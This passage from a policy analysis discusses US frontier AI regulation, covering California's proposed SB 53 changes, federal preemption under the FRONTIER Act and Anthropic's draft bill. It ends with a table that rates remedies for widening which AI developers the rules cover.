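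In August 2026, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to include monitoring during training and testing and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, Engadget reports. These changes would not extend the law to more developers.

California's proposals of November 2026 might widen coverage. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". However, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the standards as applying to major developers, and Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* also refers to large ones. If the press accounts are right, the proposals would deepen oversight of companies that already report much more than they would widen coverage.

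Two of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would give officials more information. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. An employee of a testing contractor could then safely report a mistake like the one attributed to Irregular. Neither recommendation is law yet. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

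### Federal bills and preemption

A federal law could apply one rule in every state, but it could also prevent states from covering more developers, an effect called preemption. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's view that neither the president nor an agency can override state laws without an act of Congress.

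The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft from the same pair in June. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

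Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the state laws. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a court applied that clause to all AI developers, a state could not extend its disclosure rules to a laboratory that trains models at 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal law would not cover it either. The bill preserves states' control over their own purchasing, so audit conditions in public contracts might become one of the few ways a state could still widen coverage.

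On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would replace this clause with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive. The full text is not yet public, and how a court would compare laws that differ in breadth is unclear. For example, a state law that required short reports from fifty developers might protect the public either more or less than a federal law that required detailed reports from ten.

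Anthropic's draft federal bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, argues that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He says public disclosure of testing and incident reporting are suitable areas for a common national rule. thezvi replies that the draft's standard was not very strong. Even narrow preemption of this kind would greatly affect coverage, because disclosure and incident reporting are the main duties in the state laws.

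Companies have good reason to want a single set of rules, since different definitions and deadlines add legal work without necessarily making anyone safer. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few reports from frontier developers would cost.

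The main argument against writing a fixed threshold into federal law, made by ARI, is that Congress may take years to update it, even when members agree that a change is necessary. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct an outdated definition fairly easily. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to have authority to decide which models and developers the law covers. A fixed threshold would do the most damage if the federal law also preempted state laws, because states could not fill the gap while Congress delayed.

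Congress is unlikely to settle the matter quickly. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they will need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet accepted Trahan's changes and that she may proceed without him.

### Comparing the remedies

The table rates each proposal on four tests. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and assume the capability lag stays at several months.

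| Remedy | Risk added to coverage | Burden on small developers | Ease of checking | Effect on foreign and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, no revenue test | Moderate at first, then shrinking | High | Depends on developers' own figures | Covers the leading ones on paper |
| No more than a year behind the best model | High | Moderate with graded duties | Good for released models | Covers the leading ones on paper |
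| Measured capability or designation | High | Low if officials do the testing | Good for open weights, poor for secret models | Can cover any of them on paper |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Small, but includes rich laboratories with little revenue | Very low | Good where accounts are audited | Little |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | None directly; may reveal hidden developers | Very low | Fair | Only those that rent from cooperating providers |
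| Forms required by repositories | Small | Low | Officials can check that a form exists, but not easily that it is true | Strong until developers move elsewhere |
| Duties on commercial hosts | Moderate | Low for developers, moderate for hosts | Good | Strong for hosted models, none for private copies |
| 10^24 operations for derivatives | Small | Moderate | Fair | Covers companies that build on foreign models |
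| Conditions in public contracts | Small | Low, and avoidable | Good | Only those that want public customers |
| Public testing | No new duties, but better information | None | Good | Strong for open weights |
| Sharing of reports between governments | No new duties, but more officials informed | None | No better than the original report | Strong where the EU already receives reports |

Legal coverage can overstate compliance, because developers abroad may ignore the law. In the earlier example with twenty equally risky developers, adding four foreign ones would raise coverage from 25 to 45 percent. If each had a one-in-four chance of complying, the expected gain would be 5 percentage points instead of 20. Adding two well-funded American laboratories that would almost certainly comply would gain about 10 points.

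A legislature with limited political support could therefore start by adding a research-spending threshold for domestic developers, set well below $1 billion, and funding routine tests of open-weight models. Neither measure would burden many small companies, and the tests would not require a foreign developer's cooperation. The most valuable next addition would be a power to designate individual models, because it could cover a dangerous model that met none of the numerical thresholds.
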